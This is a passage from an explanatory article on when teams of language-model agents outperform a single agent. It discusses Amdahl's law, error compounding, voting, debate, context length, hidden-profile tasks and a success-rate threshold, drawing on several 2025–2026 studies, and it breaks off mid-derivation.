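A separate context window can help even when nothing runs in parallel. Suppose a customer-support agent is diagnosing a faulty product and needs to look up the order. The full order history may take more than 2,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the fault. A subagent can read it in its own context window and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

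One difficulty is that the subagent has to identify what matters. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which one subagent finds a security flaw that affects what another should look for. The finding has to go through the orchestrator, which must identify it as relevant, and details are often lost after several such handovers.

Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, found that the best way to organise the same agents depends on the task. They ran ten agents on a test called ProgramLab, either as one group or as separate teams, and the better structure gained up to 13 points.

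### How much time parallel work can save

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl published an argument about the limits of adding processors to a computer, and the resulting formula applies equally well to agents. Suppose a single agent takes one hour, and a fraction $p$ of that work can be spread over $s$ agents. The remaining $1-p$ takes as long as before, while the parallel part takes $p/s$. The speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

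$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share that can run in parallel | 2 agents | 5 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

If half the work has to happen in order, five agents save 40% of the time, and no number of agents can save more than half. On the board question, the orchestrator's planning and final synthesis are the part that has to happen in order. If they took a tenth of the single agent's time, even a thousand subagents could not make the team ten times faster.

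The formula overestimates how fast teams work, since it assumes that assigning work and exchanging messages take no time and that every agent is equally fast. It also leaves out accuracy. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, found that teams can do worse than a single agent on planning tasks where each step depends on the last.

### Twenty functions and up to five agents

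*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. All agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write 20 short Python functions for a statistics library, a sales-data pipeline or a graphics library.

The experimenters controlled how much could run in parallel by linking some functions in a chain, where an agent could not start on one until the one before it was finished. In the highly parallel version, two functions formed the chain and the other 18 were independent, so $p$ was 0.9. The chain had ten functions in the mixed version ($p = 0.5$) and 16 in the serial version ($p = 0.2$).

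In the first experiment, each agent received a fixed list of functions before it started. Mieczkowski and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, report a speedup of 2.19 on the highly parallel tasks, significantly below Amdahl's limit. On the serial tasks, teams were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens.

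Amdahl's formula understates the possible speedup on these tasks because it assumes that nothing else happens while the serial part runs. One agent could work through the chain while the others write the independent functions. If all the functions took equally long, five agents could finish the highly parallel version five times as fast as one, compared with 3.57 times under Amdahl's formula. The teams therefore fell further short of a perfect schedule than they did of Amdahl's limit.

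In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and could message each other about the choice. These decentralised teams had a median speedup of 0.88, so a typical one was slower than a single agent. The teams with fixed lists had a median speedup of 1.36. Larger decentralised teams used more tokens but were no faster.

The agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished work, and tried to write functions that depended on others not yet written. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for the teams with fixed lists. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

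Self-organised teams also sent many more messages. Five agents form ten pairs that may need to talk, while a coordinator needs only one link to each agent. Some of the messages didn't help with the task, as when one Claude agent reported in 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked. Fixed lists did not eliminate useless messages. In one run with Gemini, they made up 45% of the replies, including "Great job Dev1 on completing task-10!" from an agent with nothing to do.

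With fixed assignments, by contrast, a slow agent held up everyone else because no teammate could take over its work. The median gap per round between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds with fixed lists and 1.42 seconds in the self-organised teams. Such delays are more likely in larger teams. If each of five agents has a 10% chance of being slow, at least one of them is slow 41% of the time. Anthropic's 2025 research system had the same problem, because its orchestrator waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before continuing and could not redirect them in the meantime.

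A few details limit what these experiments can show about real teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with fixed lists centralised, but a short program assigned the tasks using dependencies that were already known. No model had to work out how to divide the job, which is where Anthropic's orchestrator went wrong with the chip shortage. The agents also reported their own functions as finished, and the software didn't check that the functions passed their tests. The self-organised teams may have done worse than reported, because the analysis left out runs that still failed after being repeated. Those teams needed 91 repeat runs because they ran out of time, while the other teams needed none.

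### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If a check after every step repairs half the errors, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the task 60% of the time. To reach 90%, the checks would have to repair about nine errors in ten.

Errors still compound when the steps run in parallel. If 20 subagents each get their part right 95% of the time and the answer needs every part, the answer is right only 36% of the time. Splitting works better on tasks that tolerate errors. A list of board members with one company wrong is still useful, but a chain of calculations with one wrong number may not be.

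A common way to add checks is to give a separate subagent the finished work and a list of requirements. Anthropic finds that this works well because the checker needs little background. It can run the tests without knowing how another agent wrote the code. The main problem is that checkers approve everything after one or two tests pass, so Anthropic recommends telling them to run the full set. Its guide to coordination patterns also warns that a checker told only to decide whether the work is good will approve almost anything.

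A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may also share that agent's misunderstandings. Suppose shared misunderstandings cause a fifth of the errors in the 20-step example. Even if the checks repair all the other errors, each step still fails 1% of the time, so the task succeeds at most 82% of the time, however often the agents repeat the checks. A program that tests the result doesn't share the model's misunderstandings, though it can only catch errors its author thought to test for.

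### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied an extreme form of checking to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. To have a 95% chance of getting them all right, a model could average only about one error per 20 million moves.

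Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a new agent, an instance of GPT-4.1 mini, which is a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. The agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It had to return the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next agent.

For every move, the software drew several answers and counted them as votes until one answer was three ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of $k$, the right answer wins with probability

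$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

At an error rate of one in 1,000 per move, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion. A run of a million moves would then succeed about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the same run would contain about a thousand errors. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move.

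This method needs small steps. If each agent made 100 moves, two votes would agree only when all 100 moves matched. At an error rate of 1% per move, only 37% of answers would be entirely right. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

The run produced no errors. Voting among copies of one model should work on this kind of task, because the model's mistakes were mostly random slips. When the model answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. A few moves were harder for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

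To reduce shared errors, the software discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them increased the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

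Few real tasks divide this easily. The prompt gave the agents a strategy, and the only history they needed was the current position of the disks, which fit in a few lines. Each answer was short enough for a program to compare exactly. The researchers also knew the right moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose the necessary voting lead before starting. An investigation of a company's accounts has none of these properties. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that steps requiring insight remain future work, although they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents also vote on how to divide the problem.

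The paper calls the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that a single agent could not have solved the puzzle. This is true only of an agent that has to write out the moves itself. As the paper partly concedes, a single agent that can run code could solve the puzzle with a short program, but the tests excluded models with tools.

The puzzle is also entirely serial because each move depends on the one before. The parallel fraction $p$ in Amdahl's law is therefore zero, and only the votes on a single move ran in parallel. Splitting the work among a million agents saved no time, but it let each agent start with a short, clean context, and errors were caught before the next agent could build on them.

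### Small models with a good orchestrator

Dividing a task might also let several small models replace a large one. Tests on the open-weight Qwen3 family compared a team of models with 8 billion weights each to a single model four times the size of each. In the team, an orchestrator could call on subagents to search the web, write code or read files, while the large model used its tools directly. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, the team matched or beat the large model. When the orchestrator and the large model both had reasoning switched on, the team also made fewer tool calls across the benchmarks (476 against 698) and averaged 8.5 seconds per question instead of 34.3.

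The small team's advantage may not come entirely from the division of labour. The large model reread its entire history before each step, while the orchestrator worked from a short summary of what it had done so far. A single agent could keep such a summary too. Removing the summary lowered the small team's score on competition mathematics from 55.0% to 36.7%, but lowered its score on GAIA by only about one point. Removing the web searcher lowered the GAIA score by nearly ten points.

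The orchestrator's ability mattered more than the subagents'. Letting the orchestrator reason before acting produced the largest gains and added only 0.6 seconds per question, because better plans needed fewer steps. Letting the subagents reason added 6.1 seconds and either helped little or lowered accuracy. In one case, an orchestrator without reasoning called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row. With reasoning, it detected the problem and found the answer with a single web search.

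These tests covered only one family of fairly small models. A more general reason to put the strongest model in charge, as Anthropic did with Opus and Sonnet, is that a mistake in the plan affects every part of the task that follows from it, while a subagent's mistake usually affects only one part. If the orchestrator forgets to assign a company, for example, better subagents can't do much to fix that.

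## What is lost and gained when models exchange messages, at equal computing cost

A subagent that reads dozens of pages and reports ten lines leaves almost everything out. The team is worse off than a single agent that read the pages itself if the orchestrator later needs an omitted detail, but it may be better off if most of the pages were irrelevant. Partly for this reason, and partly because researchers measure computation differently, some tests using equal computation favor teams and others favor single agents.

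### Why a message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a single agent should do at least as well as a team that uses the same number of reasoning tokens. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $C$ the full context, which is everything the single agent can see, including its own reasoning so far. Let $M$ be the messages that team members send each other.

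Their main premise is that the team makes $M$ out of $C$ and nothing else. Anyone who already has $C$ then learns nothing more about $Y$ by reading $M$. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory,

$$I(Y;M) \leq I(Y;C)$$

Here $I(Y;M)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much $M$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If a subagent reads the retailer's annual report and sends back only "operating profit rose", the message omits the warehouse sale, and the model that receives it cannot recover that fact by reasoning about the message.

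The lowest possible error rate with $C$ is no higher than the lowest possible with $M$. A single agent with $C$ could write the same $M$ for itself and apply the same rule as a team member who reads $M$, so it could match the team's error rate. It might also find a better rule that uses details missing from $M$.

The remaining premise is that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, and real models don't. The inequality concerns the information present in $C$, not what a model can extract from it. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors, so a message listing them adds no information, but it is far more useful to anyone who needs the factors. Likewise, ten accurate lines can be more useful to a model than the 200 pages they came from. Tran and Kiela allow for this by writing $\tilde{C}$ for the degraded context that a model effectively works from. $I(Y;\tilde{C})$ may be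 smaller than $I(Y;M)$.

The premise about $M$ can also fail. A subagent that runs a search can report information the single agent never had. A fair test would let the single agent run the same search, but the proof covers only teams that reason about the same material.

### Single agents and teams on multi-hop questions

Answering a multi-hop question requires linking several facts, as in "Where was the founder of the company that built this bridge born?" Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all without tools, on multi-hop questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Budgets ranged from 100 to 10,000 reasoning tokens. The single agent could spend the whole budget on one chain of reasoning, while each team had to split it among its members.

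In the sequential team, a planner split the question into ordered steps and each worker received the earlier workers' outputs. Another team worked on separate subtasks in parallel, and a third gave the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate, two models answered and criticised each other's answers, and a judge chose between them. The last arrangement had several models answer independently, again with a judge instead of a vote. These are the average percentages of correct answers across all four models and both collections:

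| Arrangement | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential team | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent was three points ahead of the best team. At 10,000 tokens, three of the teams had caught up, but the budget was a cap, and the single agent used much less of it than they did. With Qwen3 on FRAMES, the single agent and the judged answers both scored 26.3%, but the single agent used 1,307 reasoning tokens on average and the judged answers used 5,571.

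Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget above 100 tokens. This is slightly too strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 500 tokens on FRAMES, debate scored 66.0% and the single agent 60.0%, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. On MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single agent at every budget. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering closed most of that gap. With 5,000 tokens, it scored 45.5% and debate 47.0%. Small differences deserve little weight because a few of the published confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates.

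Gemini's figures are also the least reliable, because Google's budget setting is a guide rather than a hard limit. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 tokens, reported usage for Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1,687, but the displayed reasoning text came to only about 359. Teams displayed more reasoning than a single agent at the same setting, probably because each call started a new block of reasoning.

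Whether models keep to the token limit matters most at the lowest budget, where teams appeared to win easily. On FRAMES with a nominal 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% as a single agent and 64.9% in a debate, but the single agent reportedly used 84 reasoning tokens and the debate 317. On the two open-weight models, which kept to the limit, no team beat the single agent by more than about six points.

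The single agent and the sequential team failed on partly different questions. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the team was right on 72. Both were wrong on 714, compared with about 560 if their failures had been independent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 39.2%, against 33.1% for the single agent. The team tended to do better than the single agent when it considered more possible answers, and worse when it drifted from the question.

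### Debate and mixture-of-agents, round by round

In the usual form of debate, the agents answer alone, then read each other's answers and revise at the same time. After a fixed number of rounds, a program takes a majority vote. Three agents and three rounds produce nine answers, and the prompts get longer each round because earlier exchanges stay in the agents' contexts.

A mixture-of-agents works in layers. In the first layer, several models, called proposers, each answer alone. Each proposer in the next layer receives all the answers from the layer before and writes a new one that combines them. In the last layer, a single aggregator writes the final answer. With five proposers per layer and four layers, this produces 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16 answers. Despite the name, all the proposers can be copies of one model. Proposers receive only the previous layer's answers, so their contexts don't keep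 growing. Since there is no vote, the aggregator can give an answer that no proposer gave.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) compared debate and mixture-of-agents with self-consistency in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, a paper from the ACL conference's student workshop. They used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. A single answer scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much compute, the best results were 68.7% for self-consistency, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents. Debate therefore led self-consistency by 1.3 points at comparable compute, and mixture-of-agents led by 2.7.

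Those leads are small for a test of this size, since each score has a margin of error of about three points. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked each method's best configuration on the same questions, which favours methods with more settings to try. Still, the pattern was fairly consistent. Self-consistency levelled off at about ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to five proposers and four layers, its best configuration. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency for budgets up to three times the computation needed for a single answer.

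The proposers mattered far more than the aggregator. Accuracy was 69.6% with 70-billion-weight proposers and an 8-billion-weight aggregator. With the sizes swapped, it was 52.9%, well below a single answer from the large model. An aggregator only receives answers that are already written, so it can't improve the other models' work by planning it well, as an orchestrator can.

Most of the apparent conflict between the workshop paper and Tran and Kiela comes from their different baselines. Wunderlich and colleagues compared teams with a vote over separate short answers, while Tran and Kiela compared them with one long chain of reasoning. Wunderlich and colleagues could not test that alternative because Llama 3.1 isn't trained to reason at length. The two papers roughly agree where they overlap, since debate also beat independent answers in Tran and Kiela's averages at every budget below 10,000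 tokens. A debate can therefore beat a vote and still lose to a single reasoning model given the same total budget.

The tasks and the measures of computation differ too. MMLU-Pro questions are multiple choice, whereas multi-hop questions require a chain of recalled facts, and a message can omit one of them. Tran and Kiela counted only reasoning tokens, while Wunderlich and colleagues estimated processing time from the number of arithmetic operations and the time needed to move the model's weights from memory.

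### How much comes from discussion and how much from voting

Debate ends in a vote, so part of its gain over one model may come from the vote alone. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effects of voting and debate by counting the votes before any discussion. They ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer averaged 62.0%, the best form of debate 69.9%, and the vote without debate 72.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 72.1%, 73.8% and 76.9%. The vote without debate also took less computation, since it needed only the first round.

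The Qwen result depends heavily on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best overall form of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and that form of debate averaged 73.4%.

Choi and colleagues explain the weakness of debate with a model in which each agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose the tally has a total of $S$, and a share $p$ of it is on the right answer. In each round, the agent receives $N$ answers and adds one to the tally for each. If every answer is right with probability $p$, the expected new share is

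$$\frac{pS + pN}{S+N} = p$$

On average, debate doesn't change agents' belief in the right answer, a pattern mathematicians call a martingale. Individual agents do change their minds, but towards whichever answers happened to come up. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) points out that debate may still change how correlated the agents are. If they persuade each other of the same wrong answer, the final vote can't correct it.

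This explanation's weak point is that a tally counts answers and ignores the reasons for them, such as the footnote about the warehouse. If right answers usually come with better arguments, debate should raise accuracy. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence, but a system in real use has to estimate which answers are correct.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a stricter test with 23 open-weight models. They compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine separate answers, so both methods generated nine answers. Debate beat a single answer by three to seven points where there was room to improve. Compared with the vote, it tied on arithmetic, school mathematics and general knowledge, and lost by 2.3 points on common-sense questions.

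The discussions corrected some mistakes. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. A vote can't overturn its own majority, but using the same amount of computing to collect more independent answers was at least as useful as discussion. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In a test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and stayed about the same after later ones.

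Ferreira and colleagues also found that the software had cut off some debates without warning when they grew too long for the context window, a fault that could affect other studies. Fixing it raised debate's score from 1.8 points below voting's to level with it.

Other 2026 papers mostly found that discussion adds little on average. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with agents that revised their own answers without contact with each other. On a hard set of general-knowledge questions, the isolated agents did as well or better with all three models. This suggests that much of the improvement usually credited to other agents' messages comes from making a second attempt. Self-revision doesn't always help, though, and it scored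 below a single answer in Wunderlich and colleagues' tests.

### When a shorter report helps

None of those questions came with much text to read. Tran and Kiela tested the effect of worse context by damaging the reasoning Qwen3 had written before answering. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led the sequential team, 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team led, 22.5% to 20.0%. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

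Random tokens are a crude substitute for a long working history. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, instead model a context that grows as the agent works. They measure the loss at each step as minus the logarithm of its chance of success, so that losses add up over a task. Suppose the loss rises by $\lambda$ for every token of context, each step adds $k$ tokens, a handoff note takes $s$ tokens, and the information missing from each note costs a further $h$. If every step goes to a fresh agent, the team wins once the number of steps $L$ satisfies

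$$L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

With their example values ($\lambda = 0.000005$, $k = 400$, $s = 300$, $h = 0.02$), the right-hand side is 21.5, so the team wins from step 22 onwards. If longer contexts do no harm, $\lambda$ is zero and the single agent always wins, as in Tran and Kiela's proof.

To test this, Anchan and Sen had a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, keep a running balance through a ledger of transactions. Some entries reversed an earlier one and gave only its number, so the amount had to come from the history. One agent worked through the whole ledger, while the team started a fresh agent every five transactions with a note from the one before. The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% per step when its context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. These are the percentages of 100 ledgers that ended with the right balance:

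| Transactions | Single agent | Fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

At 100 transactions, both sides generated about 10,000 tokens per ledger. On the shorter ledgers the team generated more, mainly because of the notes.

The result is better evidence for short contexts than for teamwork. All the agents were copies of one model, so a single agent that wrote itself a note and cleared its history should do about as well. The model also had little room to reason, with at most 512 tokens per step. In a separate test with irrelevant padding, its arithmetic was as good with 63,000 tokens of context as with 100, but it left out the requested answer line a quarter of the time, usually after getting the number right.

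Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, use the information bottleneck, a method of judging a summary by how short it is and how much relevant information it keeps. If a worker has context $C_i$ and sends the next worker a message $m_i$, the gain from summarising is

$$G_i = H(C_i \mid m_i) - \beta\,\Delta_i$$

The first term is the information the message leaves out. $\Delta_i$ is the part of that information the next worker needed, and $\beta$ is the weight on losing it. Yu and colleagues argue that $\beta$ is higher for strong models, which can find what they need in a long history and so gain little from a shorter one. If the message is the entire context, both terms are zero and the team is equivalent to a single agent.

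The formula describes a trade-off but can't predict a score. $G_i$ isn't accuracy, and Yu and colleagues neither measured $\beta$ nor calculated how hard each task was to summarise. Their experiments are more informative. They gave a team and a single agent the same list of subtasks and the same limit on steps. The team passed on summaries, while the single agent kept its whole history. The table shows the team's advantage in percentage points, with the weakest model on the left:

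| Task | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Filling in a table from searches (WideSearch) | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Office software (WorkBench) | Exact names, times and IDs | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Strict travel requirements (TravelPlanner) | Details of the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

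Summaries helped when the next worker needed little information, and they helped the strongest model least. These gains depend partly on the comparison, because the single agent had to follow the team's plan. When the single agent planned its own work on the household chores, it scored 90.3% with the strongest model, slightly above the team's 89.5%. With the weakest model, the team still scored higher, at 54.5% to the single agent's 36.6%.

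A strong model can also gain a lot when a task is divided well among agents. Anchan and Sen cite a task from *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) that involves several investors' transactions and long tables of prices. When experts designed a team that handled each investor separately, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0% with self-consistency to 96.5%, at 16% higher cost. Six frameworks that design teams automatically gained at most 6.6 points, at roughly two to five times the cost. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the experts' design. Anchan and Sen argue that shortening the context can't help a model that already fails on short contexts.

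### Four agents with different pieces of the evidence

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study groups in which no member starts with enough evidence to choose correctly, but the members can work out the right decision once they pool their facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts these tasks to language models.

Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know of three strengths of Ana's and one of Ben's. Each also knows of another strength of Ben's that the other agents don't. Each agent therefore counts three strengths for Ana and two for Ben, although the full evidence favours Ben by five to three. Without discussion, Ana wins the vote four to nil. Using four different models wouldn't help, because each agent would still be missing three of Ben's strengths.

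Anthropic tested groups of four agents on decisions of this kind about hiring, investments and property, with 400 episodes per model. The agents discussed each decision, then voted between two options. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models scored between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

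The comparison did not equalize compute, but the single agent presumably also needed fewer tokens. One agent could take in all the facts uncompressed, so each member could have begun by listing everything it knew. Anthropic compares the failure to that of human groups, which settle on what everyone already knows. Members with other facts either never mention them or don't press them once a consensus has formed. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes a related bias in people, who tend to share the facts that support the option they already prefer.

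Discussion can also correct errors that voting alone can't. For Mythos 5, a vote without discussion would nearly always have been wrong, but the vote after discussion was usually right. If all the facts fit into one context window and nothing prevents sharing them, though, giving them to a single agent is simpler and more reliable. If that isn't possible, the agents should probably list their facts before any of them states a preference.

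### What to hold equal

Whether a comparison is fair depends on which resource both sides may spend equally. Two of the experiments above show how much this choice matters. Each figure is the first arrangement's use of a resource divided by the second's:

| Resource | Debate against nine votes (Ferreira and colleagues) | Fresh agents against one long-running agent, 100 transactions (Anchan and Sen) |
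|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| All tokens, read and generated | 3.4 | about 0.1 |
| Elapsed time | 1.6 | not reported |

Both comparisons are almost exactly equal in generated tokens. But the debaters had to read each other's answers every round, so counting the tokens that models read makes the team look worse in that experiment. It makes the team look much better in the other, where the long-running agent had to reread its whole history at every step.

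Holding reasoning tokens equal is a sensible way to test whether dividing up the thinking improves it. But reasoning tokens don't include prompts, so the messages a team reads aren't counted. Counting all generated tokens includes the messages a team writes, but still not the computation needed to read them.

Measuring cost in money counts both the tokens read and the tokens generated, at the provider's prices. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 to read and $5 to generate. On the longest ledgers, the single agent read 2.0 million tokens and would cost about $2.05 per ledger, while the team read 0.2 million and would cost about $0.25. Discounts for rereading the same text would narrow the gap. Prices change, so a result at equal cost may not hold a year later.

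With enough hardware, nine separate answers can run in parallel and take little longer than one. Each round of a debate lasts until the slowest model finishes, and a single long chain of reasoning can't be split up. Someone waiting for an answer might therefore prefer a vote among separate answers even where the long chain is slightly more accurate, while a company processing a million documents overnight would care more about cost.

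## Predicting from the single model's success rate whether a team will help

Developers can usually measure a single agent's success rate on a task before they build a team for it. In the 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of their study, Kim and colleagues argue that this rate is the most reliable predictor of whether a team will do better. They find that adding agents can help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, but is unlikely to help above that.

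### Nine models on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid. Teams usually had three agents, plus an orchestrator if the structure included one. Four sets of tasks gave 180 combinations of model, structure and task set. Two more sets added 80, with eight models each because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every structure had the same prompts and tools, and Kim and colleagues aimed to keep computing budgets equal too.

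These are the average success rates in per cent, in order of how well the single agents did:

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 (independent) |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 (independent) |
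| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| Minecraft crafting plans (PlanCraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |
| Office software (WorkBench) | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 (independent) |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agents, but individual results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse. The best team beat the single agents on all three task sets where single agents scored below 45%, though by less than a point on Terminal-Bench. Every team did worse than the single agents on the software bug and crafting plan tasks, where single agents scored above 45%. On the office tasks, however, decentralised teams gained 3.5 points even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

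### Financial analysis and crafting plans

The agents' step-by-step records show why the results for finance and Minecraft differ so much. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's regulatory filings, and spent its third to seventh turns moving between sources without examining any in depth. The centralised team gave the news and regulators to one subagent, the filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, and the orchestrator combined their reports. In terms of Amdahl's law, most of this work could run in parallel.

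Even independent teams did 57% better than single agents on the financial questions, so most of the gain seems to come from covering more sources, and a smaller part from having an orchestrator.

One of the Minecraft tasks was to craft a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in two rows of three), moved the blocks to the crafting grid and crafted it. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful. The messages between them used up budget that the single agent spent on the plan. Every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent on these tasks.

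Extra computation may also explain part of the financial gain. According to the paper's appendix, a single agent could take up to ten steps, while a centralised team's three subagents could each take three steps in each of up to five rounds, for a maximum of 45. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralised teams 27.7. Kim and colleagues report equal budgets of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but also that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams. Since the two had almost the same success rate overall, the teams must have used about three times as many tokens of some kind. The teams' losses on Minecraft are more convincing because they came despite this extra computation, which also makes their gains on finance less convincing.

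Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent's share of a fixed budget becomes too small beyond three or four agents, but in their own test Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven. When they mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored two to five points higher than the reverse. With only 100 questions, that gap could easily be chance. In the tests on Qwen3, however, the orchestrator's ability mattered more.

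### Where the 45% comes from

The threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to the 260 results that predicts a success rate from such things as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Each predictor is in standard deviations from its own average. Only two of the terms enter the calculation. If $N$ is the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and $P$ is the single agent's success rate on the task, they are

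$$0.040\,N - 0.236\,P N = N\,(0.040 - 0.236\,P)$$

When $P$ is average, and so equal to zero, adding agents raises the predicted success rate slightly. The benefit shrinks as $P$ rises, and it disappears where the bracket is zero:

$$P^* = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.17$$

This is 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. The conversion looks slightly off, because single agents averaged 46.6% and a point above that should be in the high forties or around 50%.

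The uncertainty in the 0.040 matters more. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data don't establish that it is positive. Across that interval, the formula gives thresholds from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, or very roughly from 40% to 60%. The calculation also holds the other variables in the regression constant, including the amount of communication, but communication grows when a developer adds agents.

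Some threshold of this kind is plausible on general grounds. Suppose a single agent succeeds on a share $s$ of tasks, and that switching to a team repairs a share $b$ of its failures but spoils a share $a$ of its successes. The gain is then

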